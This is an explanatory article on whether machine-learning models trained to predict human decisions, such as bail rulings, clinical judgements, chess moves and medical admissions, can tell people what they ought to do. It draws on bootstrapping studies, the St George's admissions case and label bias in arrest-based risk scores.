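# Can AI Trained to Predict Human Decisions Advise People on What They Ought to Do?

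## How does predicting a decision differ from recommending one?

A machine-learning model trained on records of human decisions estimates what people are likely to decide. Researchers and companies have built such models for court rulings, loans, medical diagnoses and online shopping, and today's chatbots grew out of models that predict human writing. People often use these estimates as advice. For example, a court might treat a prediction that most judges would jail a defendant before trial as a reason to jail him. Whether the prediction is a reason depends on how well the judges in the records decided, and on what it means to say that a judge *ought* to do something.

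At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested man waits for his trial at home or in jail. Suppose the court has three programs. The *ruling model* estimates a 70% chance that a judge will detain him. The *risk model* estimates a 20% chance that the police will arrest him again before trial if he goes home. The *verdict model* prints a single word, "detain".

The two percentages are predictions. A *prediction* is an estimate of what will happen or what someone will decide. A *recommendation* is a statement of what someone ought to do, and it requires a standard of better and worse as well as facts. "Detain" is worded as a recommendation, but nobody has yet told the judge what standard it is based on.

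Business software has a similar division. Moesmann and Pedersen (2024), in *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications*, trace it to a 2010 IBM paper that separated describing the past and predicting the future from prescribing an action. They describe prescribing as suggesting the best course of action "with respect to certain goals". A delivery company can forecast traffic and the risk of failed deliveries, but it can't use those forecasts to choose the best route until it has a goal, such as burning less fuel.

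### What the model learns

All three programs can be built with the same method, supervised learning. The designers collect past cases. Each case has features, written X, such as the charge, the defendant's age and his earlier convictions, and a *target* (also called a label), the recorded quantity that the model has to predict. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the formula on the past cases, measures how far its outputs are from the targets, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the total error. After many rounds, the output for a new case is close to the average target among similar past cases. For a yes-or-no target, that average is the share of cases where the answer was yes, so the ruling model's 70% means roughly that judges detained seven in ten defendants with similar features.

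Nothing in the procedure checks whether those seven detentions were wise. It rewards agreement with the record.

The risk model instead predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, an outcome that can be observed only for defendants whom judges released. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* points out that nobody can observe whether a defendant held on bail would have appeared for trial. New arrests are also a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for what the designers want to know about, which is offending. The police record arrests, not all offenses.

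A model that predicts rulings can be useful without advising judges how to rule. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, a paper from 2017, describes a model that covers nearly two centuries of US Supreme Court decisions and correctly predicts 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' individual votes. The paper offers the model to court observers, litigants, citizens and markets. A litigant can use the forecast to decide whether to appeal because she already knows that she wants to avoid a hopeless case. A justice who reads that she will probably vote to reverse learns something about her habits but gets no new argument about how to decide the case.

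### Actual and considered choices

She might still reason that her habits are good ones, and that a forecast of them is therefore worth following. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, supply a notation that shows what this reasoning takes for granted. They write D(X) for the choice a person actually makes and D\*(X) for the *considered choice*: the one she would make if she had all the information feasibly accessible at the time, fully understood the context and had thought the matter through. The difference is the error:

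ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

D\* does not require foresight. If the judge releases the man after careful thought and the police arrest him a week later, release may still have been the considered choice. D\* also does not require anyone to deliberate, since the definition concerns the choice a person reaches, however they reach it.

Ludwig and colleagues match different ways of treating people's choices to different assumptions about ε. Someone who argues for leaving people alone assumes that ε is zero or close to it. Someone who "nudges" people, for instance by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction, or at least that the average error has a known sign. Someone who builds a traditional recommender system, which offers people what others like them have chosen, assumes that the expected value of ε is zero given the person and the choice.

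Anyone who reads the ruling model's output as advice makes the recommender system's assumption. Training drives the output towards the average of D among similar cases, and by the definition of ε,

average of D = average of D\* + average of ε.

The output matches the average considered choice only if the last term is zero.

Suppose that a judge, on careful thought, would set bail at $2,000 for a certain kind of case, but she sets $1,500 on some mornings and, just as often, $2,500 on others, for no reason she could defend. These errors cancel out on average, so a model of her decisions will output $2,000. The part of the gap that varies from one occasion to the next is *noise*. Now suppose she also adds $1,000 whenever the file shows an old arrest that led to no conviction, though on reflection she would give such an arrest no weight. She then sets bail at $2,500 or $3,500 for these defendants,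 and the model outputs $3,000. The extra $1,000 is *systematic error*, the part of the gap that recurs in similar cases. A larger training set would only make the model's estimate of $3,000 more precise. Ludwig and colleagues warn that predicting people's mistakes more accurately may lead algorithms to amplify them.

The assumption that the judge's errors average zero has to hold within each group of similar cases. Suppose she is too harsh on defendants with an old arrest but takes $1,000 off bail for defendants with private lawyers, and the courthouse sees equal numbers of each. Her errors then average zero over the year but not within either group, so a model that has the old arrest and the private lawyer among its features will reproduce both mistakes.

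Errors matter even more when a judge can only release or detain. If careful thought would favour release in every case of a certain type, every error is a needless detention, and no opposite error can offset it. If a judge errs in 20% of such cases, a model trained on her rulings will predict a 20% chance of detention, when the considered answer is zero. Following the majority of her rulings would still give the right answer, but not if she erred more than half the time.

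Real courts show both kinds of error. In his work on the criminal justice system, Mullainathan describes how the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, and how judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. The day-to-day variation is noise. The mismatch between risk and detention may be systematic error, if the judges were trying to detain defendants according to risk.

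Defendants make errors too, as an example in Ludwig and colleagues shows. In New York City data, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence did not appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, missed appearances fell by 7 percentage points. At least some of the absentees, then, had not made a considered choice to stay away, although the courts had assumed that people who skip court want to. A model trained on the old records would have predicted their absence quite well, but nobody would have taken that prediction as advice to miss court.

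### Three meanings of "ought"

So far the standard has been the decider's own considered choice, which is only one of the things people mean when they say a judge ought to release someone.

Ludwig and colleagues take the idea of considered judgement from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about moral judgement, and extend it to everyday decisions such as how much to save. They want algorithms to help people make decisions this way. The standard has obvious appeal for a person's own savings, because people differ in what they want. But even there, the economist Nagaraj (2025) argues in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”* that reflection alone "won't carry the full normative load". He objects that a choice can survive careful reflection and still bring regret decades later, and that the definition of D\* simply excludes this problem. He imagines a seventy-year-old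 who realises that what passed his reflective test did not survive time and experience.

A judge's ruling raises a more basic difficulty because the defendant, not the judge, goes to jail. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) asks regulators to presume in favour of people's choices only when those choices are self-regarding, adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. A ruling on someone else's liberty is not self-regarding, so the ordinary reason for letting people run their own lives does not apply. The judge's considered view may still deserve weight because of her training or office.

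Institutions often set their own aims. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that judges in the city's pretrial system decide whether to release or detain defendants based on predictions of whether they would fail to appear in court. By that standard, the risk model in the example has the wrong target, because it estimates new arrests rather than failures to appear. A judge in such a system might believe, after long thought, that she should detain a dangerous man who would certainly appear for trial, even though the institution's stated aim favours releasing him.

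The morally right decision may differ from both the one a judge would make on reflection and the one that best serves the court's aim. A judge can reflect carefully and remain prejudiced, and a legislature can give its courts an unjust aim. Some people hold that it is wrong to jail an unconvicted person for what he might do, however accurate the forecast. That objection would still apply to a program that perfectly reproduced the judge's considered choices or served the court's aim.

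A recommendation therefore has to specify its standard. "Detain" can be correct by one of these standards and mistaken by another, even if every fact about the man stays the same.

### Hume's gap

In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained in his *Treatise* that writers on morals move without explanation from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be. He found it inconceivable that the second kind could be deduced from the first. According to *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant twentieth-century reading takes him to mean that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis that R. M. Hare and others call "Hume's Law".

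Scholars dispute whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. On one reading, he denies only that strict demonstration can reach moral conclusions, and leaves room for probable arguments that do. On another, he is explaining how people first acquire moral ideas. On this reading, feelings of approval and disapproval have to play a part in acquiring them, but a person who already has the ideas may draw moral conclusions from facts. The sweeping thesis also has a weakness. According to the encyclopedia, Francis Snare observed that Hume, on the sweeping reading, simply assumes that no factual statement is already evaluative.

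The bail case does not wait on that dispute. "Judges detain 70% of defendants like this one" does not entail "this judge ought to detain him", and someone who thinks the figure makes detention *probably* right still owes an account of why. The natural account has two parts:

- Judges' errors in cases like this one are small or scattered enough that the usual ruling matches what they would decide on careful thought.
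- A court ought to do what its judges would decide on careful thought.

The claim about errors is factual and could be false. Records of rulings alone cannot settle it, because they contain D but not D\* or ε. A 70% detention rate could come from a court that gets every case right or from an overly harsh court that would detain 40% if it took more care. The claim about what a court ought to do is the added premise that bridges Hume's gap. Someone who cares about the institution's aim or about moral rightness will want a different premise, and the claim about errors must then change too, because errors would no longer be measured against D\*.

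### One risk, two recommendations

For the risk model, the bridging premise can be a number. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule, which is to estimate the probability of each possible outcome, assign a cost to each combination of action and outcome, and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The cost can be money, wasted time, or the severity of an illness.

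Let p be the probability that the man does serious harm if the judge releases him, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of detaining him. Assume that detention prevents the harm. Release then has an expected cost of p × H, and detention costs C. Detention is the better choice when p × H is greater than C, which is to say when p is greater than C/H. That ratio is the threshold. Suppose the risk is 20%, and count the cost of detention as 1:

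| Cost of the harm | Threshold (C/H) | Expected cost of release | Cost of detention | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.8 | 1 | Release |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0 | 1 | Detain |

The prediction is 20% in both rows. A court with a 25% threshold is willing, at the margin, to jail four people to prevent one harm, while a court with a 10% threshold is willing to jail ten, and arrest data cannot show which court is right.

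The calculation also assumes that detention is equally bad whatever the man would have done if released. Elkan likewise insists that refusing a loan has the same effect on a bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The assumption is plausible for jail, since the defendant loses his liberty and perhaps his job either way. But someone might say that nothing is lost by locking up a man who would have done harm. The threshold then becomes C/(C + H), which is 20% when the harm is four times as bad as detention, and the risk posed by the man in the example is exactly 20%.

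Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a legitimate purchase annoys the customer and costs the bank $20, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. If the chance of fraud is 10%, the bank does better by approving a $50 purchase and refusing a $1,000 one, even though the $1,000 purchase is 90% likely to be legitimate.

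The economist Alex Albright, who studies bail algorithms, told the Minneapolis Fed that people usually think of algorithms as affecting decisions through their predictions, but that algorithms can also inform recommendations. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a threshold, and it is easy to choose one without noticing. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, explains that the library's standard yes-or-no classifier switches its answer at a probability of 50% by default, and calls this "most likely not optimal". With that default, the risk model's 20% becomes "release", and by the arithmetic above, the programmer has treated the harm as only twice as bad as detention. The ruling model's 70% becomes "detain", which reports what most judges did. The verdict model in the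 example printed "detain", and the judge cannot tell from that word whether it reflects a weighing of costs or a count of how her colleagues ruled.

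## When does a model of human decisions choose better than the people it copies?

A model trained only on a person's decisions can decide better than she does, because people are inconsistent and a formula always gives the same answer for the same case. Psychologists fit a formula to an expert's judgements and then use the formula in place of the expert, a method they call *bootstrapping*. It works when the expert's errors are mostly noise, but it doesn't correct systematic errors.

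### Why noise averages out

Suppose that in one kind of case, the judge who sets bail averages $200 above her considered choice, and her individual decisions typically vary from that average by $400. In hundreds of dollars, her systematic error is 2 and her noise is typically 4.

A common score for such decisions is the mean squared error: square each error, then take the average. If b is the systematic error and n is the noise on a given day, the squared error is

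(b + n)² = b² + 2bn + n²

The noise averages zero, so 2bn averages zero as well, and the judge's mean squared error is 2² + 4² = 20.

If a model is fitted to 100 of her decisions in cases of this kind, the independent noise falls from 4 to 0.4, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. It then adds only 0.16 to the score. With thousands of decisions, the noise almost disappears, but the extra $200 remains.

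The model also has an error of its own, its *misfit*. Its formula may be too simple to express how the judge combines the facts, or she may respond to things that the file leaves out. If the misfit is 1 and has nothing to do with the other errors, the model's mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5, a quarter of hers. A steadier judge with a stronger bias gives the opposite result:

| | Systematic error | Noise | Misfit | Judge's mean squared error | Model's mean squared error |
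|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic judge | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Steady judge | 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 16 + 4 = 20 |

The judge's systematic error adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which one is lower. The model does better whenever its misfit is smaller than the judge's noise, however biased she is. If the erratic judge set bail $4,000 too high on average, she would score 1,616 and her model 1,601. The model would still do better, but nobody should take its advice, because it would also set bail $4,000 too high on average.

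The arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the judge is too harsh on young men with an old arrest. A formula that only adds up separate factors can't fully copy that habit, because it depends on the combination. If the judge's systematic error is 2 and the formula's misfit is −1, they partly cancel, and the squared error is 1 instead of the 5 that independent errors would give. Scheduling could instead make the model's errors larger. If the judge is harsher when she is tired, and the court hears its drug cases in the late afternoon, a model of her decisions will predict harsher rulings in drug cases. Her tiredness would only add noise if the schedule were random, but here it adds systematic error.

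### Models of clinicians

The best-known test of bootstrapping is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Clinicians had diagnosed each patient as psychotic (out of touch with reality) or neurotic (disturbed but still in touch with it). Each patient had also filled in a long personality questionnaire, which yielded eleven scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to use only these scores to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic.

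For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula, which multiplies each of the eleven scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights to match that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated both the ratings and the formula's results with the diagnoses, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. The typical correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

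The standard here is the recorded diagnosis, not what each psychologist would have said on careful thought. The logic of the comparison is the same, and Goldberg sets it out in two equations:

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses. Here it was 0.46.
- G is the correlation between the psychologist's formula and that best formula, on average 0.68.
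- Rₛ is how well the psychologist's formula predicts her own ratings, on average 0.77.
- C measures whether she picks up on real patterns that no linear formula can express. It averaged 0.08.

With these numbers, the formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's ratings stray from her own formula, which lowers her accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. Her feel for more complicated patterns adds about 0.05, which brings her close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured.

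The formula thus did 0.03 better than the psychologist but 0.15 worse than the best linear formula. The larger gap comes from G, because the psychologists gave some scores too much weight and others too little, and a formula fitted to their ratings does the same.

The results varied by hospital. In the setting where the psychologists were most accurate, with 200 patients, all 29 formulas beat the psychologists they copied. In another, with 181 patients, the misfit was larger than the noise, and the typical psychologist beat the formula by 0.20 to 0.13. C was 0.19 there, the highest of the seven settings, so the psychologists had apparently noticed something that a weighted sum could not capture.

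Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each patient. This pooled judgement reached 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to the pooled judgement reached 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula's imperfect fit reduced accuracy more than removing the remaining noise improved it. The drawback of pooling is that all 29 psychologists have to judge every patient.

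Pooling several people's decisions can offset their individual systematic errors, which modelling one person can't do. If one psychologist always overrates a certain score and another always underrates it, the two errors offset each other in the average. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that when judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a formula built from their decisions will misuse it too.

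### Equal weights do as well

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in his own department's admissions in 1971. The faculty had rated 111 graduate students some years after their admission, on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes examined how well those ratings could be predicted from three facts in the application: a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, while a model of the committee reached 0.25.

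That is weak evidence on its own. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could measure its accuracy on only 23 of the 111 students. The comparison also covers only admitted students, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. But other studies had similar results. At the University of Illinois, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, and for each of the 80, a linear model of their predictions was more accurate than they were.

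In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) quotes his original explanation for why a model can choose better than the expert it copies, and writes, "I was wrong." He had thought that experts follow valid principles but apply them poorly because they have a headache, are bored or have just read an unusually strong application, and that the model extracts the principles without these sources of error.

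What changed his mind was a test that he had earlier thought too absurd to bother with. He asked an assistant to build linear formulas with random weights. The assistant first arranged each factor so that a higher value pointed to a better outcome, then drew the sizes of the weights by chance, 10,000 times for each study. If the experts' models worked because they captured the experts' wisdom, formulas that contained none of it should have done worse. Dawes also tried giving every factor the same weight, after putting the factors on a common scale. These are the average correlations with the true outcome:

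| What people had to predict | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

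Random weights beat the models of the experts in three of the five studies and did slightly worse in the other two, while equal weights beat those models in all five.

By 1979, Dawes had concluded that these models do well because a linear formula's results depend little on its exact weights. If X and Y are unrelated factors on the same scale, a formula that counts Y double (X + 2Y) and one that counts X double (2X + Y) have outputs with a correlation of 0.80. Almost any sensible weights, including the expert's, will therefore produce nearly the same ranking. The formula beats the expert because it applies the expert's weights consistently.

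This weakens the idea that a model of people's decisions distills their expertise. The people in these studies did contribute something important, since they knew which facts to look at and whether each should raise or lower a prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at choosing and coding information and bad at combining it. But a department that wanted consistent admissions could have written down its factors and added them up, without fitting a model to the committee's past decisions.

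This tolerance for wrong weights also requires every factor to have the right sign. If someone gives X and Y equal weight but subtracts Y when she should add it, her formula has zero correlation with the correct one. A model fitted to her decisions would also subtract Y.

Bootstrapping has also seemed to fail at least once. In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years, and asked them to predict which would. The officers averaged 74% correct and linear models of them averaged 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which suit linear formulas badly. He rescaled those ratios and refitted the models to the same decisions, and 72% of the models then beat their officers. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly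 and beat 31 of the 43 officers.

### Chess by majority vote

A model can cancel noise in bail amounts by averaging them, but choices among options, such as chess moves, can't be averaged, so their noise has to cancel in some other way. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how this happens in programs that learn chess only by predicting the moves of human players. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that such a program outperforms the best of the people who produced its data.

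A perfectly trained program would give each move a probability equal to the share of players who choose it in that position. If it then picks its move at random in those proportions, it plays as if a random player from the data chose each move. Its average result is the average of the players' results, so it can't do better than the best player. Zhang and colleagues start by proving this, and it holds even with unlimited training data.

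The solution is to change how the program picks its moves. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly a program favours its most probable options. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares them, and they become about 66%, 24% and 11% after rescaling. At 0.1, the leading move gets more than 99%. Near zero, the program always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted on it.

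The vote can choose better than any of the voters, as a small example shows. Suppose three players each understand a different third of all positions. Each player finds the best move in the positions he understands and picks at random among ten moves in the rest. He is right 40% of the time, because he knows the best move in a third of the positions and guesses it in a tenth of the others. In any given position, the best move gets the full vote of the player who understands the position and a tenth of a vote from each of the other two, which makes 40% of the total. Every other move gets less than 7%. A program that copies them will therefore be right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, like the players, and every time at a temperature near zero.

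Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this case, and another for a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random, which is the same situation as Goldberg's inconsistent psychologist. Their main theorem covers any group of players. At low temperatures, the program outperforms the best player if and only if always choosing the most popular move would earn more on average than the best player does. The proof assumes that every player contributes equally in every position and that the program has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. In real chess, the first assumption fails after about fifteen moves, because most positions by then have never occurred before, and the program has to generalize from similar ones.

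To test the theory, the team trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on games from an archive of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess server. The team gave the programs each game as a line of text with the moves and the final result, but no board or rules. Each program trained only on games between players below a certain rating, a number that rises with playing strength. The team then had each program play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, set to three of its weaker levels.

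| Highest rating in the training games | Rating of the program at a temperature near zero |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No better than its best players |

The gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the program's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but in some positions it rose by more than five. This fits how weaker players lose, which is by making reasonable moves and then blundering. If players blunder in different places, the vote removes the blunders.

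Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 program failed because its players erred in less varied ways. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a noisy 2000-rated one. Their data do show that moves vary less as the rating limit rises, at least in positions common enough to measure. But they tested only three rating limits, so this remains a hypothesis. A program of this size that isn't shown the board may also simply have trouble getting past 1500, whoever it learns from. The team also found that low temperatures helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia articles. They claim only that voting removes errors, not that it finds solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

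### When the crowd blunders

Suppose that 60% of the players in the data fall for the same trap, and the other 40% find the right reply. A program trained on their games falls for the trap 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 69% of the time at 0.5. Near zero, it falls for the trap almost every time and does worse than the average player, who avoids it 40% of the time.

Lower temperatures thus help where the most popular move is good and hurt where it is bad. The program's confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how much the players agree. Zhang and colleagues could tell that their programs had improved because chess has a standard other than popularity. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and an engine can estimate who is ahead during play, but most bail decisions have no such check.

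The team set up its ratings with two kinds of chess program, which show the difference between recommending a move and predicting one. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and replies, estimates the chance of winning from the resulting positions, and picks the move that comes out best. The Maia programs imitate people. Their developers trained each one on players from a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000, to predict how players of that strength would move.

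If most players in the 1100 rating band fall for a trap, a Maia program that models them is correct to play the losing move, while the same move from Stockfish would be a fault. Someone preparing for a game can use Maia to guess what her opponent will do and Stockfish to choose her own move, given that she wants to win. If she used Maia to choose her own move, she would be assuming that players in that band mostly get such positions right.

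### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, set out to automate the first screening of applications, a slow job he did himself as one of the assessors. About three-quarters of applicants never got past this stage, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, and wrote a program to do the same. It didn't learn from data in the modern sense, but he kept adjusting it until its scores matched the panel's, as a training procedure does.

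*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a medical-journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum also describes the figure as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed. That is a different measure, but on either one the program copied the panel closely. By 1982 it did all of the initial selection.

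Franglen also hoped to remove the inconsistencies in his colleagues' work, and the program did so by giving every applicant with the same details the same score. But the panel had been marking down women and people with non-European names, and the program did too. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law, later found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost an average of three for their sex.

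Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw this happen in November 1986. According to his account in *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020), he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, which gave 37. High scores were bad, and Evans told him that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that the commission reported.

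Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected bias already in the system.

The school had tested the program by measuring how well it agreed with the selectors, which could not have revealed the problem. If Franglen had deleted the penalties for names and sex, the program would probably have agreed with the selectors less often, and so scored worse. When an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, he replied that they came from past admissions data and would make little difference. The rules did come from that data, but that didn't justify them.

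It isn't clear that the penalties were errors by the selectors' own standards. Collier writes that many of the staff were racist and sexist, and that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Some of those selectors might have stood by the penalties after careful thought. The program may therefore have matched their considered choices quite accurately, but it was wrong by the standard of either the law or what the applicants deserved every time a penalty cost someone an interview.

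The program made the discrimination easier to prove. A selector who turned down a woman with a foreign name could always point to something else in her application, but Collier could change two entries, leave the rest alone and see how the result changed. He later said St George's differed from other schools in that the part racist people played there had been "quantified". Other schools may have been worse. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, where no program recorded the selectors' habits.

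The commission published its report on 25 February 1988. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School*, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The school also tried to trace the people it might have wronged and offered places to three of them.

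## What does a model learn when arrests stand in for offences?

The program at St George's copied the selectors' prejudices because the selectors' decisions were its target. A court that doesn't want to copy its judges can instead train a model on what defendants do after release, as the designers of the risk model in the bail example tried to do. But they chose new arrests as the target, and for an arrest to happen, an officer has to learn of the offence, identify a suspect and decide to arrest him. The risk model therefore predicts partly what defendants will do and partly what the police will do.

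Real tools have similar targets. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) lists three that are common in American courts: failure to appear for trial, a new arrest within a fixed period such as two years, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The court can see whether a defendant turns up, but it has to rely on the police to learn of new offences. Two scores in the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, are accurately named "New Criminal Arrest" and "New Violent Criminal Arrest", but a judge worried about public safety may easily read them as the risk of a new crime.

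The difference between arrests and offences would matter less if it were the same for everyone. If the police missed half of all offences, regardless of who committed them or where, a model trained on arrests would halve everyone's estimated risk but still rank defendants correctly. *Label bias* is a systematic difference between a proxy, such as arrests, and what it stands for. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) explains that predictions are systematically wrong when errors in the proxy are correlated with the features the model uses.

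### Two districts

Suppose a city has two districts whose residents offend equally often, but the police patrol one of them more heavily:

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a released defendant offends | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an offence leads to an arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of a new arrest | 10% | 5% |

A model with district as a feature will predict 10% and 5%. Both are correct, and the model will pass if the court checks them against later arrests. But if the court detains everyone whose score is above 8%, it will jail defendants from the heavily policed district and release equally risky ones from the other.

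Label bias also affects the features, because past arrests are usually among them. Take two men with two past arrests each. Where half of all offences lead to an arrest, two arrests suggest about four offences. Where a quarter do, they suggest about eight. The man from the lightly policed district has probably offended more, so he is probably more likely to offend again. Suppose a defendant's chance of offending again is 10%, plus 5 percentage points for each past offence:

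| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of another offence | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of a new arrest | 15% | 12.5% |

The man from the heavily policed district is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to commit a crime. A model that uses the district will rank him as the riskier man. If the city has equal numbers of such men in each district, a model that leaves the district out will give both men 13.75%. That is much too low an estimate of either man's chance of offending, but it doesn't rank them in the wrong order.

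The estimate of eight offences is probably too high. People who have committed eight offences are rarer than people who have committed four, and some men with two arrests in the lightly policed district were unlucky to be caught twice. Correcting the estimate makes the difference between the two men smaller but doesn't reverse it.

### Why more information can make predictions worse

Designers of risk tools often give a model every feature they have, on the theory that a useless one will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this can fail when the target is a proxy. They start with a causal diagram in which Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are his past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are his past and future arrests. The arrows in the diagram amount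 to four equations:

B₀ = βZ + other causes of past behaviour

B₁ = βZ + other causes of future behaviour

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + chance

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + chance

The number α measures how much enforcement raises arrests for the same behaviour, β how much the neighbourhood affects behaviour, and γ how much behaviour affects arrests. People who have offended before tend to offend again, so δ measures how strongly the other causes of past and future behaviour are correlated. Every variable is scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one.

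There is evidence that α is above zero for some offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. In another study, researchers used mobile phone movements to estimate actual speeding and found that neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding received different numbers of tickets.

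In the diagram, arrows from both the neighbourhood and past behaviour point to past arrests. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a *collider*. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those from more heavily policed neighbourhoods have offended less on average, because policing accounts for more of their arrests. Policing and offending are therefore negatively related within that group, even if they are unrelated in the population. The two men in the example differ in this way.

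A *covariance* is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour (β = 0), the covariance between enforcement and future behaviour among people with the same past arrests is −αγδ. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 in their simulation, which makes this covariance −0.064. The covariance between enforcement and future arrests is +0.31. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise the scores of people from heavily policed neighbourhoods when it should lower them slightly.

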